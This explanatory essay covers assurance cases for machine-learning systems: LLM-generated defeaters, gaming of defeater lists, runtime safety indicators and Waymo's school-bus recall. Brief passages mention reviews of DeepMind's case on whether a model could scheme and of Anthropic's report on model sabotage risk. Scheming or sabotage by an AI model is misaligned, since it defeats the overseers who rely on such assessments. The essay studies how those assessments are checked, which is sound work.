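The grades are lower when the claim is about the model's abilities in use rather than the tests, but all six are still on the side of confirmation, which is milder than the counter-cases would lead a reader to expect. The reviewers also treat two stealth tests differently in the two exercises. In the grading, they say the results count for little because they are about as easy to explain in other ways, such as by the model's persuasiveness, but in the counter-case they use the same results as weak evidence *against* DeepMind's claim.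 Reviewers who set out to find faults therefore also need someone to check their standards.

The reviewers didn't publish numerical scores. They considered the necessary probabilities highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the real dispute was whether the tests measured the right thing. They found the exercise valuable because it made them examine the evidence from different angles, but the outputs were "not directly useful". They recommend the exercise if time permits.

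In 2020, Bloomfield and Rushby had called confirmation measures a "valuable and necessary antidote" to confirmation bias. Robin Bloomfield was also one of the people behind the DeepMind review, which makes its lukewarm verdict more credible, although it reflects the experience of only two people with one case. (For the same reason, the review's praise for Assurance 2.0 deserves some caution.)

### Reviewers with more access

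The DeepMind reviewers say the work most comparable to their own is that of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR reviewed Anthropic's 2025 pilot report on the risk of sabotage by its models, and then the report on Claude Opus 4.6 in March 2026. The DeepMind reviewers say the main difference is that they had only limited engagement with the developer.

Without close contact with the developer, the reviewers spent much of their time reconstructing the system. They drew up their own model of it, with 11 components ranging from the language model to the people who can shut it down, and analysed how it could cause harm. With closer contact, they could have rejected the case early and asked for the missing documents. An outsider also can't tell whether a missing document doesn't exist or the developer just hasn't published it. For claims about oversight, the reviewers want logs and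 evidence that the controls were in use.

More access can narrow a review, because reviewers who start with the developer's list of risks may stop looking for others. The DeepMind reviewers therefore recommend that outsiders write their own list of risks and their own view of the weakest points before reading the developer's. A team like METR's could do this and still benefit from the access.

### Doubts written by language models

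A language model can list doubts about an assurance case in minutes, including some that the engineers have stopped noticing. In *Evaluating the Effectiveness of GPT-4 Turbo in Creating Defeaters for Assurance Cases* (2023), Shahandashti, Sivakumar and colleagues put 22 questions about eliminative argumentation to OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. Two researchers rated the answers from 1 (totally correct) to 5 (incorrect), and the average was 1.40. This showed that the model could answer questions about the notation and write sample defeaters, but not that it could find a flaw in a real case.

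*AI-Supported Eliminative Argumentation* (Viger, 2025) summarises a more realistic test, in which a language model wrote 171 defeaters for two existing cases, one for a car's adaptive cruise control and the other for the system that protects the Large Hadron Collider from its own beam. About 52% of the defeaters were specific about what was wrong, where and why. About 5% were irrelevant or incoherent beyond repair.

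In a separate study, eight practitioners used the tool while developing assurance cases and added about 32% of the generated defeaters to the cases. In this study, people alone found about 23% of the defeaters, and the model alone found about 30%.

If both percentages are shares of the same total, people and the model both found the remaining 47%. This overlap allows a rough estimate of how many defeaters both missed, using the capture-recapture method that biologists use to estimate fish populations. Of every 100 known defeaters, the model found 77, and people also found 47 of those 77, or 61%. If people find 61% of *all* defeaters, the 70 they found imply a total of about 115, so both missed about 15. The true number is probably higher, because defeaters that are hard for people to think of are often hard for a model too.

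Viger argues that a model's errors are fairly harmless here, because a false defeater creates unnecessary doubt rather than false confidence. This is true of each defeater individually, but someone has to deal with every one, and a long list can create false confidence if people assume it is complete.

It is also surprisingly hard to say which defeaters are good. Rohlinger, Ratiu and Wagner (2026), in *Automating Quality Assessment of LLM-Generated Defeaters*, went back to the same set of 171 and compared the ratings of two human reviewers, who had scored the "what", "where" and "why" of each defeater from 0 to 2. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa:

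> kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. For the "why" of the cruise-control defeaters, the two reviewers agreed on 42 of 75, or 56%. Because both scored most defeaters 2, chance would have produced 57% agreement, so kappa was −0.02. The highest kappa, for "where" in the same case, was only 0.44. A different reviewer could therefore have reported a very different figure from Viger's 52%.

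Rohlinger and colleagues trained software to rate defeaters, using those on which the two people had agreed. The software may well be more consistent than people, but it learned from the easy cases, and consistent ratings could still be wrong.

All these figures are a poor guide to current models. The 171 defeaters date from 2024 or earlier, and Rohlinger and colleagues reuse them without testing a newer model. Viger's team has published the defeaters and the software that generates them, so repeating the study with a 2026 model would take little work. *LLMs as Judges* (2025), by other researchers, explores the broader question of whether language models can review whole assurance cases.

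### Gaming the list

*Defeater Cards* warns of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out, misclassifies or selectively includes defeaters to make the case look robust. The simplest version is to pad the list with doubts that are easy to answer, which now takes almost no effort with a language model.

Suppose a model gives the cone team 200 doubts. The team enters the 60 it can answer in a minute each and dismisses the other 140 as duplicates or out of scope. The record then contains 60 doubts with sensible answers, and looks more thorough than the record of a team that struggled with five. This can happen without bad faith, because busy people naturally start with the questions they can answer.

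Checking a random sample of the dismissals can detect this, but counting can't. If 7 of the 140 were serious, an outsider who reads 20 of them has a 67% chance of finding at least one, and reading 40 raises the chance to 91%. The team has to keep all 200, with a reason for each dismissal, and must not choose the sample itself.

A team can also enter a serious doubt but rate it as minor, so that nobody has to resolve it before launch. If a company pays reviewers per defeater, they can inflate the count by splitting one problem into six.

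*Defeater Cards* suggests formal criteria for completeness, third-party assessment, and software that extracts doubts from logs and past failures. Logs are harder to game because the people writing the case don't choose what goes into them.

### Which safeguards are worth having

**Separate teams.** The ten new defeaters in the DeepMind review are some evidence that outsiders notice different things. A team should also keep its first impressions, so that it can check later for points it failed to follow up. All six outside reviewers read the case alone before discussing it, and their first notes together already included many of the problems they later worked out in detail. When they compared their findings with those notes at the end, they found several significant points that nobody had followed up, including that DeepMind had asked whether the model *could* scheme but not how likely it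 was to try.

Outside reviewers need the right task as well as independence. Under Defence Standard 00-056, a contractor appoints its own safety auditor, who must be independent of the areas under audit. That auditor checks whether the contractor has followed its safety management plan. If the plan doesn't include wet nights, even a flawless audit would leave the problem in place. The ministry can appoint a second, independent auditor, whose wider role includes judging whether the plan itself is appropriate.

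The cone team could reserve 300 hours for people outside the team to look for failures, and agree in advance that nobody may move those hours to launch preparations. This protects the search from deadlines but doesn't ensure that it is thorough. To test the searchers, the team could give them an old version of the detector without mentioning its trouble on wet nights. If they don't find the problem, they may be missing others.

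Searchers have to set the stopping rule before they begin, because people tend to stop searching when they like the result. For example, the search might end after 40 hours without a new credible defeater. By the same rule of thumb as for test passes, the searchers could still be finding defeaters at a rate of up to 3/40 per hour, or about one every 13 hours, so another 40 hours might turn up three more. The estimate also applies only to these people using these methods, and someone new might find a defeater within a few hours.

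Publishing the dismissed doubts, with reasons, lets outsiders challenge the dismissals. Some reasons will contain security details or trade secrets. The reviewers of DeepMind's argument suggest that developers say what they have withheld and what role it plays in the argument, and show it to trusted reviewers where possible. A bigger obstacle is that publishing attracts criticism that a developer could avoid by publishing nothing. DeepMind published its argument, its tests and ten of its own doubts, and received a long list of faults. The reviewers praise DeepMind for publishing and recognise that their criticism might discourage other companies from doing the same.

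None of this work shows that the safeguards lead to better decisions. The DeepMind review covers one case and has no comparison group. Viger's study recorded which doubts people and the model found, but not whether anyone made a better decision as a result. SCSC acknowledge that the literature they draw on doesn't typically provide reliable ways to reduce bias, and cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that people can at best learn to recognise situations where mistakes are likely.

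A controlled study of a safeguard, such as a protected search budget, would be feasible. Researchers could plant serious flaws in half of a set of assurance cases and give all the cases to two groups of reviewers, only one of which could use the safeguard. They could then compare how often each group approved a flawed case and how often it rejected a sound one. They would need both rates because a group that rejected every case would never approve a flawed one.

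In the meantime, teams can reasonably choose among these practices by how much effort each takes. Writing down a stopping rule takes an hour, and keeping dismissed doubts on record takes little more, so nearly any team can do both. Four person-months of outside review is harder to justify for a cone detector on a closed test track than for a car on public roads.

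## Updating the record from operation

So far, all the evidence in the cone team's record comes from planned tests and searches. Once the cars are on public roads, the fleet will pass more cones in a week than the team could film in a year, often in conditions that nobody planned. Some of those encounters will support the claims in the assurance case and others will contradict them. Before launch, the team has to decide how to add evidence from the road to the record and what that evidence will change there.

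### Assurance cases that change after launch

Most assurance cases describe a system as it was when somebody approved it. Belle, Hemmati and Lethbridge call these cases static in *A vision for the dynamic safety assurance of ML-enabled autonomous driving systems*, and warn that they may become obsolete or inaccurate once the system is in use. A dynamic assurance case adds monitors that check during operation whether its claims still hold.

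Herd and Heinemann trace the idea to *Dynamic safety cases for through-life safety assurance*, by Denney, Pai and Habli (2015). Under its principles, developers should keep calculating their confidence in the safety of ongoing operations and write the case formally enough for software to help. The paper's cycle of work begins with identifying where the argument is uncertain. A later stage is to analyse data from operation and update confidence in the claims it affects.

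*Reconciling safety measurement and dynamic assurance* (Denney and Pai, 2024) does this with ordinary probabilities. A team starts with probabilities based on what it knew before launch, updates them with counts from operation, and recalculates the risk for the whole system. For example, the cone team assumed that its guard would miss 2% of approaches on wet nights. Suppose the team gave that assumption the weight of 100 observed approaches, and the guard then missed 10 of the first 200 wet-night approaches in service. The updated estimate is 12 in 300, or 4%. Since wet nights make up 5% of all approaches, two approaches in a thousand may now be without protection. That is twice the car's whole allowance, so its safety case no longer holds, even though the detector has not changed.

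Belle and colleagues go further and propose an assurance case in which software writes some of the claims while the car is driving, and makes the car pull over if confidence falls below a threshold. They also point out that GSN has no symbols for monitors or live updates. Their paper is a plan and contains no tests. Even with better notation, nobody could review a claim written while the car is moving before the car relies on it.

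### Indicators with a claim behind them

UL 4600, an American safety standard for autonomous products, introduced safety performance indicators (SPIs) for self-driving cars. An SPI is a measurement with a threshold, tied to a particular claim in the safety case. If the measurement crosses the threshold, that is evidence against the claim. An ordinary performance figure, such as average trip length, isn't tied to a safety claim, so the safety case stays the same when the figure gets worse.

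Lagging indicators count outcomes, such as accidents or the times a human driver had to step in. Leading indicators give earlier warning, for example by counting the objects that the detector classified with low confidence. The cone team might choose these:

| Claim | Indicator | Threshold | Kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| The detector finds cones early enough | Share of cones that it first reports at less than 100 metres | 5% in a week | Leading |
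| The lens stays clean | Minutes of driving with a blurred image | 10 per car per week | Leading |
| The car avoids standing cones | Cones hit | 1 | Lagging |

A team that relied only on the last row wouldn't discover a dirty lens until the vehicle had hit a cone. The first two rows aren't enough on their own either, because a failure in the brakes or the planning software wouldn't affect those figures.

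Under UL 4600, crossing the threshold means the claim is violated. That works for a threshold like "one cone hit", but a threshold for a failure rate has to allow for chance. Suppose the fleet makes 10,000 approaches a month and the claim allows one failure per thousand approaches. If the detector exactly meets the claim, the team should expect ten failures a month, and chance alone will produce more than ten in about 42% of months. If the alarm is set to go off at more than 15 failures, it will go off falsely in only about 5% of months, and it will still go off in 84% of months if the failure rate doubles. The team has to do this calculation before launch, because it will be tempted to move the threshold after the first alarm.

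Favorable evidence from operation is harder to incorporate than unfavorable evidence. Herd and Heinemann note that in a qualitative assurance case, a safety performance indicator (SPI) can either refute its claim or leave it unchanged. A year without violations therefore has no effect on the case until someone reviews the case and records that result.

### Monitors that start from an objection

In *Identifying run-time monitoring requirements for autonomous systems through the analysis of safety arguments* (2023), Hawkins and Ryan Conmy use the safety argument to decide what the system must monitor, rather than just monitoring what the car already records, which is easy. For each claim in the argument, they ask what could happen in operation to challenge it and what counter-evidence would show that this was happening. The system then has to monitor that counter-evidence.

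The cone case assumes, for example, that road crews put out ordinary orange cones:

1. **Challenge:** a crew has put out yellow ones, and the detector doesn't recognise them.
2. **Counter-evidence:** the car's laser sensor reports a row of cone-sized objects where the camera detector reports nothing.
3. **Trigger:** this happens for three objects in a row.

The team would not have thought of comparing the two sensors this way from a list of available data. The comparison is also part of the argument from the start, so when the trigger fires, the team can see at once that an assumption has failed and which claims depend on it.

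The method finds only the challenges that people think of. If nobody wonders about yellow cones, the car has no monitor for them. Some situations will also cause both the component and its monitor to fail. For example, a cone lying flat may be too low for the laser sensor to detect and too unfamiliar for the camera system to recognize.

In *Towards an argument pattern for the use of safety performance indicators* (2024), Ratiu and colleagues say that developers who use these indicators must also argue that they chose sufficient ones, that they collect and analyse the violations, and that they respond to them. Any of these can fail unnoticed, so Ratiu and colleagues add "meta-SPIs", indicators that check the other indicators. The meta-SPIs act as defeaters in the argument.

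One useful meta-SPI for the cone team would be the number of failures it first heard about from somebody else. If a road crew complains about a near miss and the fleet's own data shows nothing unusual, both the detector and the indicators have a problem. Another could be the number of violations nobody has looked at after a week, because people will soon stop reading an indicator that raises 400 alarms a day.

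### A confidence score that moves with every window

Herd and Heinemann combine an SPI with the subjective-logic opinions they use for test results, so that belief, disbelief and uncertainty about a claim change as the car drives. They want confidence in a claim to rise slowly while there are no violations and to drop immediately when one occurs. They argue that a violation is a safety signal that calls for prompt action, while the absence of violations is weak evidence that has to build up.

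The monitor evaluates the detector over windows of ten video frames. In each frame, it calculates the share of cones within a set distance that the detector missed. If the detector missed at least half, the frame is a violation; otherwise it is a pass. For a window with eight passes and two violations, the usual prior weight of 2 gives an opinion with a belief of 8/12, a disbelief of 2/12 and an uncertainty of 2/12.

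The update rule is:

> ω′ = ¬ω_SPI ⊠ (ω ⊕ ω_SPI)

Here ω is the opinion on the claim before the window, ω_SPI is the opinion from the window, and ω′ is the result. The part in brackets is computed first. ⊕ is cumulative fusion, which adds up the counts. ¬ swaps belief and disbelief, so the window's 2/12 of disbelief becomes 2/12 of belief that the detector is violating its threshold. That belief is then applied against the claim through ⊠, the "refuting challenger".

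Herd, Kelly and colleagues introduced this operator in *Integrating Defeaters into Subjective Logic-based Quantitative Assurance Arguments* (2025). It moves belief in the claim over to disbelief, in proportion to the belief in the violation, and leaves uncertainty as it was. The simplest formula that fits this description, with *v* for the belief in the violation, is:

> new belief = belief × (1 − *v*)
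>
> new disbelief = disbelief + belief × *v*

The calculations below assume this formula. They start from the detector's results before deployment, 2,334 cones found and 106 missed.

| | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The window alone | 0.667 | 0.167 | 0.167 |
| The claim before the window | 0.956 | 0.043 | 0.001 |
| After adding the counts | 0.955 | 0.044 | 0.001 |
| After the penalty | 0.796 | 0.203 | 0.001 |

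An ordinary Bayesian update would end at the third row, where two bad frames barely change the belief because they are weighed against 2,440 test results. The penalty then lowers the belief to 0.796. The car would need about 7,550 passing frames in a row to bring it back to 0.95, which would take nearly 13 minutes at ten frames a second.

The recovery time depends heavily on the claim's initial uncertainty. Herd and Heinemann raise the uncertainty of 0.001 by hand before they use it, so the starting value is a matter of judgement. If the claim started with a belief of 0.80, a disbelief of 0.04 and an uncertainty of 0.16, the same window would cut belief to 0.67, and two clean windows would restore it. The car would then recover in two seconds instead of a quarter of an hour.

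### Three simulated drives

Herd and Heinemann tried the method in CARLA, a driving simulator, with a widely used object detector called YOLOv8. In one drive through a construction site, the detector misjudged several cones, probably because they hid one another. Belief in the claim fell along with the indicator and then recovered slowly.

In the first of three further stretches of driving, violations accumulate, and a claim that began with high belief and high uncertainty ends with lower belief and less uncertainty. The second has no violations, so belief rises and uncertainty falls. The third, a short stretch at night, ends before the monitor has gathered enough frames, and much of the doubt is still classed as uncertainty.

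The third drive is the best argument for keeping uncertainty separate, because the team can see that it needs more data from night drives before it judges the detector. The graphs show that the rule behaves as its designers intended, but not that a fall in belief predicts trouble well. To test that, somebody would have to run the rule and a simple running count on the same drives, with a detector that gets worse at a known moment, and compare how soon each one raises the alarm and how often each gives a false alarm.

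### What the score leaves out

Herd and Heinemann's monitor counts a frame without any cones as a pass. This makes little difference on a simulated construction site, but most roads have no cones. An hour on an empty highway would add 36,000 passes and raise belief from 0.796 to 0.987, even though the detector had nothing to detect. An easy fix is to have the monitor skip any frame without a cone in range.

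The threshold of one half is more awkward because it makes the indicator depend partly on how closely the cones are spaced. When five cones are in range, a detector that always misses two never triggers a violation, so belief in its performance keeps growing while it finds only 60% of them. When only one cone is in range, every miss is a violation. If a detector finds 95% of cones and its misses are independent, it violates the threshold in 5% of frames with one cone and in 1.4% of frames with four.

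The two sets of counts also can't be meaningfully added together, because the test results count individual cones, while the monitor counts frames in which the detector found more than half of the cones.

Herd and Heinemann assume that the windows are independent, and list relaxing this assumption as future work. An approach at 80 km/h lasts 4.5 seconds, long enough for four windows of the same cone. If a barrier keeps hiding the cone and each window has two violations, the rule applies its penalty four times, and belief falls from 0.956 to about 0.46, even though all the violations come from one badly placed barrier. Clean windows can raise belief too much for the same reason, since four easy looks at one cone count as forty successes.

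A penalty that takes a fixed share of belief has a deeper problem. Each pass adds less belief as the counts grow, but each violation still removes the same share. Suppose a detector violates the threshold in one frame out of every hundred, which might be acceptable. Under the formula above, belief in its claim falls to about 9% after 10,000 frames, or 17 minutes of driving, and keeps falling towards zero. A running count would put the share of successes at about 98%. Letting old evidence expire would stop belief from reaching zero, and Herd and Heinemann suggest something similar for indicators that have had no fresh data.

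Their rule deliberately departs from Bayesian updating, and a fleet operator may want an alarm that reacts to two bad frames. But the team could build that caution into the car's response instead of the estimate. It can keep an honest estimate of the detection rate and have the car slow down after any frame in which the detector missed most of the cones. The car is then just as cautious, and the regulator can still interpret the estimate. Herd and Heinemann themselves soften the immediate penalty's effect on action by suggesting triggers that respond only if a drop in confidence lasts for some minimum period.

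### When nobody labels the road

The simulator keeps a list of every cone's position, so the monitor can check the detector against it. On a real highway there is no such list, and the detector has no reliable way of telling which cones it missed.

The team can get some of the labels afterwards. A cone that the detector reports at 20 metres was almost certainly also there at 100 metres, so software can go back through the recording and mark the earlier frames as misses. This takes little effort and works well for cones that the detector finds late, but it can't label the cones that the detector never finds, which are the dangerous ones.

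Other signals can stand in for the missing labels. Disagreement between the camera and the laser sensor is a fairly direct signal. Low confidence is a weaker signal, because a detector can confidently mistake a toppled cone for litter. Some monitors look for drift, a gradual change in the images that reach the detector, such as more snow or a new camera angle. Drift is a good reason to check the detector, which is how Herd and Heinemann propose to use it, but it doesn't mean that the detector is making more errors.

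A proxy becomes much more useful once the team knows what share of failures it catches. Measuring that share requires people to label a random sample of approaches, including ones where no alarm went off. Suppose they find 50 missed cones, and the two sensors had disagreed about 30 of them. The proxy catches about 60% of misses, so if 12 disagreements remain in a month after the team subtracts false alarms, there were probably about 20 missed cones. The figure also has to come from the current fleet. A laser sensor that catches 60% of the misses in dry weather may catch far fewer in spray.

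### How much silence is worth

A month without failure reports can mean that the detector worked or that it failed and nobody noticed. The likelihood ratio from the earlier discussion of evidence can be used to illustrate the difference. Suppose the team has released a fix for toppled cones, and the fleet will have had no failures during the month if the fix worked and five if it didn't.

If the fleet's monitoring catches 60% of failures, the chance that it misses all five is about 1%. A month with no reported failures is then about 98 times more likely if the fix worked than if it didn't. If the monitoring catches only 10% of failures, it would miss all five 59% of the time, and the ratio falls to 1.7. A team with the weaker monitoring therefore learns very little from a month with no reported failures, although its report to management would look the same as that of a team with the better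 monitoring.

A lack of failure reports can also mean that the monitoring has broken down, perhaps because the cars have stopped uploading their data or the person who read the complaints has left. The team can check by planting failures, for instance by removing the detector's output from a few recorded drives, and seeing whether the monitoring reports them.

Complaints, news reports and traffic fines cover only what someone noticed and took the trouble to report. But unlike the car's records, they don't depend on the car's own perception, so they can reveal things that all its sensors missed, such as a traffic cone.

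### Waymo's cars and the stopped school buses

The best-documented recent example involves Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company. American drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arm out, because children may be crossing the road. In the autumn of 2025, Waymo's cars began driving past such buses.

Waymo explained the cause to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator of vehicle safety, in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). According to the report, the cars have features that keep them from holding up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the system predicts what other road users will do. After the release, a car that had stopped for a school bus could calculate that it was in someone's way and drive on while children were still getting on or off. The features had not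 caused this problem before.

The cars had often detected the bus and stopped correctly, so the failure was in the decision to move. An indicator like Herd and Heinemann's, applied to school buses, would have shown no problem in any window. Detecting the failure required an indicator of the car's behaviour, such as the share of stopped buses that a car passes before the stop arm retracts.

Waymo had field monitoring of that general kind. It picked up the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then drove on. Nobody had issued a fine for it. In October, engineers investigating a rise in such events found the cause. On 30 October, 38 days after the first event, a company committee decided to release a fix outside the normal schedule, and the fix reached all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. Waymo linked 12 citations and no collisions to the behaviour.

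NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report of a car driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, also on 22 September, while children were getting off. That is the only incident recorded in NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation on 17 October. But the investigators judged it very likely that there had been others, partly because the fleet was driving about two million miles a week. This is the right way to interpret a single report from a source that picks up few failures.

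### A fix, and a request to stay off the road

The school district in Austin, Texas, documented 19 cases of Waymo vehicles illegally passing school buses and asked the company to stop driving while children were travelling to and from school. NHTSA emailed Waymo to ask whether it had done so and whether it planned a recall. Waymo announced a recall on 5 December. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported that the company believed its recent updates were sufficient and declined to suspend service.

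At that point, the first cars updated had been running the new software for a month and the last for less than three weeks, and schools were closed for Thanksgiving for part of that time. Waymo had validated the fix before releasing it, so it wasn't relying only on a lack of reported problems. Still, driving on public roads had produced very little evidence either way, and the restriction would have applied for only a few hours on school days.

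Waymo responded differently to a later problem similar to the cone team's. In a 2026 recall, NHTSA describes software that might let a car enter a closed freeway construction zone and keep driving at speed. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it worked on a remedy. In assurance-case terms, it first narrowed the operating domain and planned to widen it again once it had the evidence.

### The wrong answer from Michigan

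On the morning of 12 January 2026, nearly two months after the fix, a Waymo car in Austin approached a school bus that had its lights flashing and two stop arms out. This account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends ways to prevent them.

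The car was the first vehicle in the street to stop. It then sent a question to a remote assistant, a person who advises driverless cars from an office, about whether the bus was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Novi, Michigan, answered no, and the car drove past the bus. There was no crash, and five other vehicles passed the same bus during the stop.

The outcome was the same as in September, but the known part of the cause was different. A fix that stops a car from setting off to clear the way doesn't help if a person tells it that the way is clear. This is why the team behind any assurance case needs to attach an incident to a specific claim. Waymo's internal case may be organised quite differently, but the public documents bear on claims like these:

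| Claim | Public evidence against it |
|---|---|
| The cars stay stopped while a school bus has its arm out | Every documented passing |
| The update stops cars from setting off to avoid blocking a bus | None; regulators have not published the causes of most later incidents |
| Remote assistants correctly resolve the car's doubts about a bus | The answer on 12 January |
| The cars stop for school buses at least as reliably as human drivers | Unclear without rates for both |

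The first claim is false both before and after the update, but the second could still be true. Waymo's safety board looked at how often human drivers pass school buses before it decided on the recall, which suggests that the fourth kind of claim also mattered to the company. The five other vehicles in Austin show that human drivers make this mistake too, but observations from one street on one morning are not enough to compare rates.

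The NTSB lists another incident on 14 January, involving a bus on a special-needs route, and Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle illegally passing an Austin* (2026) reports one on 25 March. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 cars to examine whether the recall remedy was adequate. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report, most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix.

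### "Most came after the fix"

The update may have reduced the rate of incidents even if most of them came after it, because the periods before and after it may be very different in length. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, from mid-September to 17 November. About fifty more weeks passed before NHTSA opened its query on 6 November 2026. If the incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, and NHTSA counted them up to the day it opened the query, about 85% would have come after the fix. If the true share was 60%, the weekly rate fell by nearly three quarters.

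Outsiders can't tell which it was because the total is confidential, as Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) explains. Even the total wouldn't be enough, since the number of cars in service may have changed and no school buses run for much of the summer. The number of passings per stopped bus, for each version of the software, would settle the question. NHTSA requested the denominator in December 2025, when its *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) required Waymo to state how many times each car had encountered a stopped school bus.

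The same letter included a question about how Waymo had first learned of each incident. The answers would amount to a meta-SPI. A month with few or no incidents detected by Waymo's own monitoring is good evidence that the cars are driving safely if that monitoring found nearly all the earlier incidents, but much weaker evidence if Waymo learned of most of them from the school district.

Waymo publicly replied to the query that it had significantly improved the cars' behaviour around school buses and had received no citations since March. The lack of citations may well reflect real improvement, but the first event on Waymo's own list led to no citation, so citations clearly miss some passings. The strength of this evidence depends on the city. Austin's buses carry cameras that photograph vehicles passing the stop arm, so several months of school without a citation there would be fairly strong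 evidence. The same record would be weaker evidence in a district without such cameras, where someone at the roadside has to notice a car with no driver, write down what happened and report it.

A recall query does not establish that the remedy failed. In *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman expects the NTSB's final report to take 12 to 24 months. Waymo's cars will keep encountering school buses in the meantime, so the company has to decide how to operate them before the official cause is known.

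## Updating the record when the component or its surroundings change

Waymo dealt with the school-bus problem by releasing new software, so its results for the old release no longer described the cars on the road. Likewise, when the cone team retrains its detector, its existing record describes the old version. Throwing away the whole record after every change would waste a lot of work, but keeping all of it would be dangerous, so the team has to decide which entries still apply.

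### Which evidence survives

Version 4.2 found 97% of the cones in light rain by day. That result stays true, but it may no longer support a claim about the detector now in the car. The team therefore has to ask what the inference from the result to the claim relies on and whether that has changed.

| Change | Evidence that usually survives | Evidence to check or replace |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining the detector | Tests of the lens washer and the brakes | Every detection result |
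| A new camera | Brake tests; estimates of how common each condition is | Every detection result; washer tests, if the lens has a new shape |
| A new prompt or tool for a language model | Tests of the other tools on their own | Results for the model and its tools working together |
| A wider operating domain | Results for each of the old conditions | The overall failure rate; everything about the new conditions |
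| New surroundings, such as yellow cones | Results for orange cones | The assumption that crews use orange cones, and every claim that relies on it |

It is easy to forget to update the overall failure rate when the domain gets wider. Suppose the detector fails on 0.1% of approaches by day and 0.4% by night. If the team extends the domain to include night, and a third of approaches are then at night, the overall rate doubles to 0.2%, even though the detector hasn't changed and every old result is still correct.

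Surroundings can also change gradually. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, point out that such drift may leave a system safe but still invalidate the tests that support one of its thresholds. For example, the cone team might use summer footage to choose the confidence level below which the car slows down. In winter light, the detector could be just as accurate but less confident, and the car would keep slowing down unnecessarily.

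### Old passes and old failures

In conventional software, engineers can often show that a change to one module can't affect another. But retraining a neural network can alter any of its weights, and each weight may influence the output for many images. Retraining on new night-time images can therefore change how the detector behaves in daylight.

Suppose versions 4.2 and 4.3 each fail on 30 of the same 3,000 approaches, but only 10 of the failures are the same. The two versions have equal failure rates, and 99.3% of the old passes are still passes. The other 0.7% are 20 approaches that 4.2 handled and 4.3 doesn't. This matters because the car's safety case allows only one failure in a thousand.

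The team can sometimes reuse old passes by showing that the two versions rarely behave differently:

> failure rate of new version ≤ failure rate of old version + share of approaches on which the two differ

If version 4.2 passed 7,500 approaches without a failure, the bound on its failure rate is 0.0004. If the team then runs both versions on 6,000 fresh approaches and they always report the same cones, the bound on the rate at which they differ is 0.0005. The new version's failure rate is then at most 0.0009, with at least 90% confidence. Testing the new version directly would take fewer approaches, but this comparison needs no labels, so the team can use ordinary recordings from the fleet. It only works for small changes, because retraining meant to alter the detector's behaviour will usually produce too many differences.

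Version 4.3 has the same camera as version 4.2 and much of the same training data, so the two probably share weaknesses, and the team can use version 4.2's failures to decide what to check in version 4.3. In software engineering, a regression test checks whether a change has brought back an old fault or broken something that used to work.

The team should also run the old version on these tests. Suppose version 4.2 fails at random on 0.4% of approaches, and the team turns 12 of those failures into regression tests by filming one new approach in the same conditions for each. Version 4.2 has a 95% chance of passing all 12, so if the team tested only version 4.3, it could believe it had repaired 12 faults when nothing had improved. A test is good evidence of a repair if the old version fails it again and the new one passes.

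### A procedure for each change

Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases*, outline a procedure for updating a case after a change. Adapted for the cone team, it might run:

1. **Identify the change.** Collect the differences between the versions, along with the monitor logs and incident reports that led to the change. Include side effects, such as a newer image-scaling library that came with the training software.
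2. **Trace what it touches.** Follow the links from the changed part to the results, assumptions and claims that rely on it.
3. **Mark the evidence.** It is valid if nothing it relies on has changed, doubtful if the change might matter, and expired if it no longer supports the current claim.
4. **Rerun selected tests.** Start with the claims that matter most for safety, and include the regression tests.
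5. **Reissue the case.** Give it a new version number, mark the old entries as superseded, and have somebody approve it before the new detector goes into the cars.

Abeywickrama and colleagues propose a framework in which each claim carries an estimate of the effort needed to renew its evidence. A team using it prioritizes claims by this estimate and by their importance for safety, then decides whether each claim needs a proof, a simulation or a manual review. A test shouldn't come first just because it takes little effort. Until doubtful evidence is renewed, the claim it supports should count as unsupported, as a claim with an open defeater would in Assurance 2.0.

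The team doesn't always have to trace a change to the top of the assurance case. Zheng and colleagues argue that if an updated part still meets the guarantees that the parts around it rely on, the team may need to re-examine only that part. For the cone detector, those guarantees cover more than accuracy. If version 4.2 measured distance from the front bumper and version 4.3 measures it from the camera, the car could brake too late even if the new detector found every cone.

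### Better at night, worse by day

Suppose the team adds 40,000 images of wet roads at night to the training set and retrains the detector as version 4.3. It hopes to lift the restriction to dry roads at night. The camera, the washer and the guard stay the same. Tracing the change gives these marks:

| Evidence | Mark | Next step |
|---|---|---|
| The washer keeps the lens clean | Valid | None |
| The guard recognises wet roads with its own sensors | Valid | None |
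| The detector finds cones at 36 metres after the guard has slowed the car | Expired | Retest on wet roads at night |
| Entry 17: 97% in light rain by day | Expired | Retest |
| Entry 18: 78% in light rain at night | Expired | Retest both versions |
| The threshold for the low-confidence alarm | Doubtful | Check it on labelled footage |

The team films new approaches and runs both versions on the footage. The table gives the share of frames in which each version reports the cone.

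| Condition | Share of approaches | Version 4.2 | Version 4.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wet road at night | 5% | 80% | 96% |
| Daylight, barrier hides part of the cone | 10% | 97% | 91% |
| Everything else | 85% | 97% | 97% |

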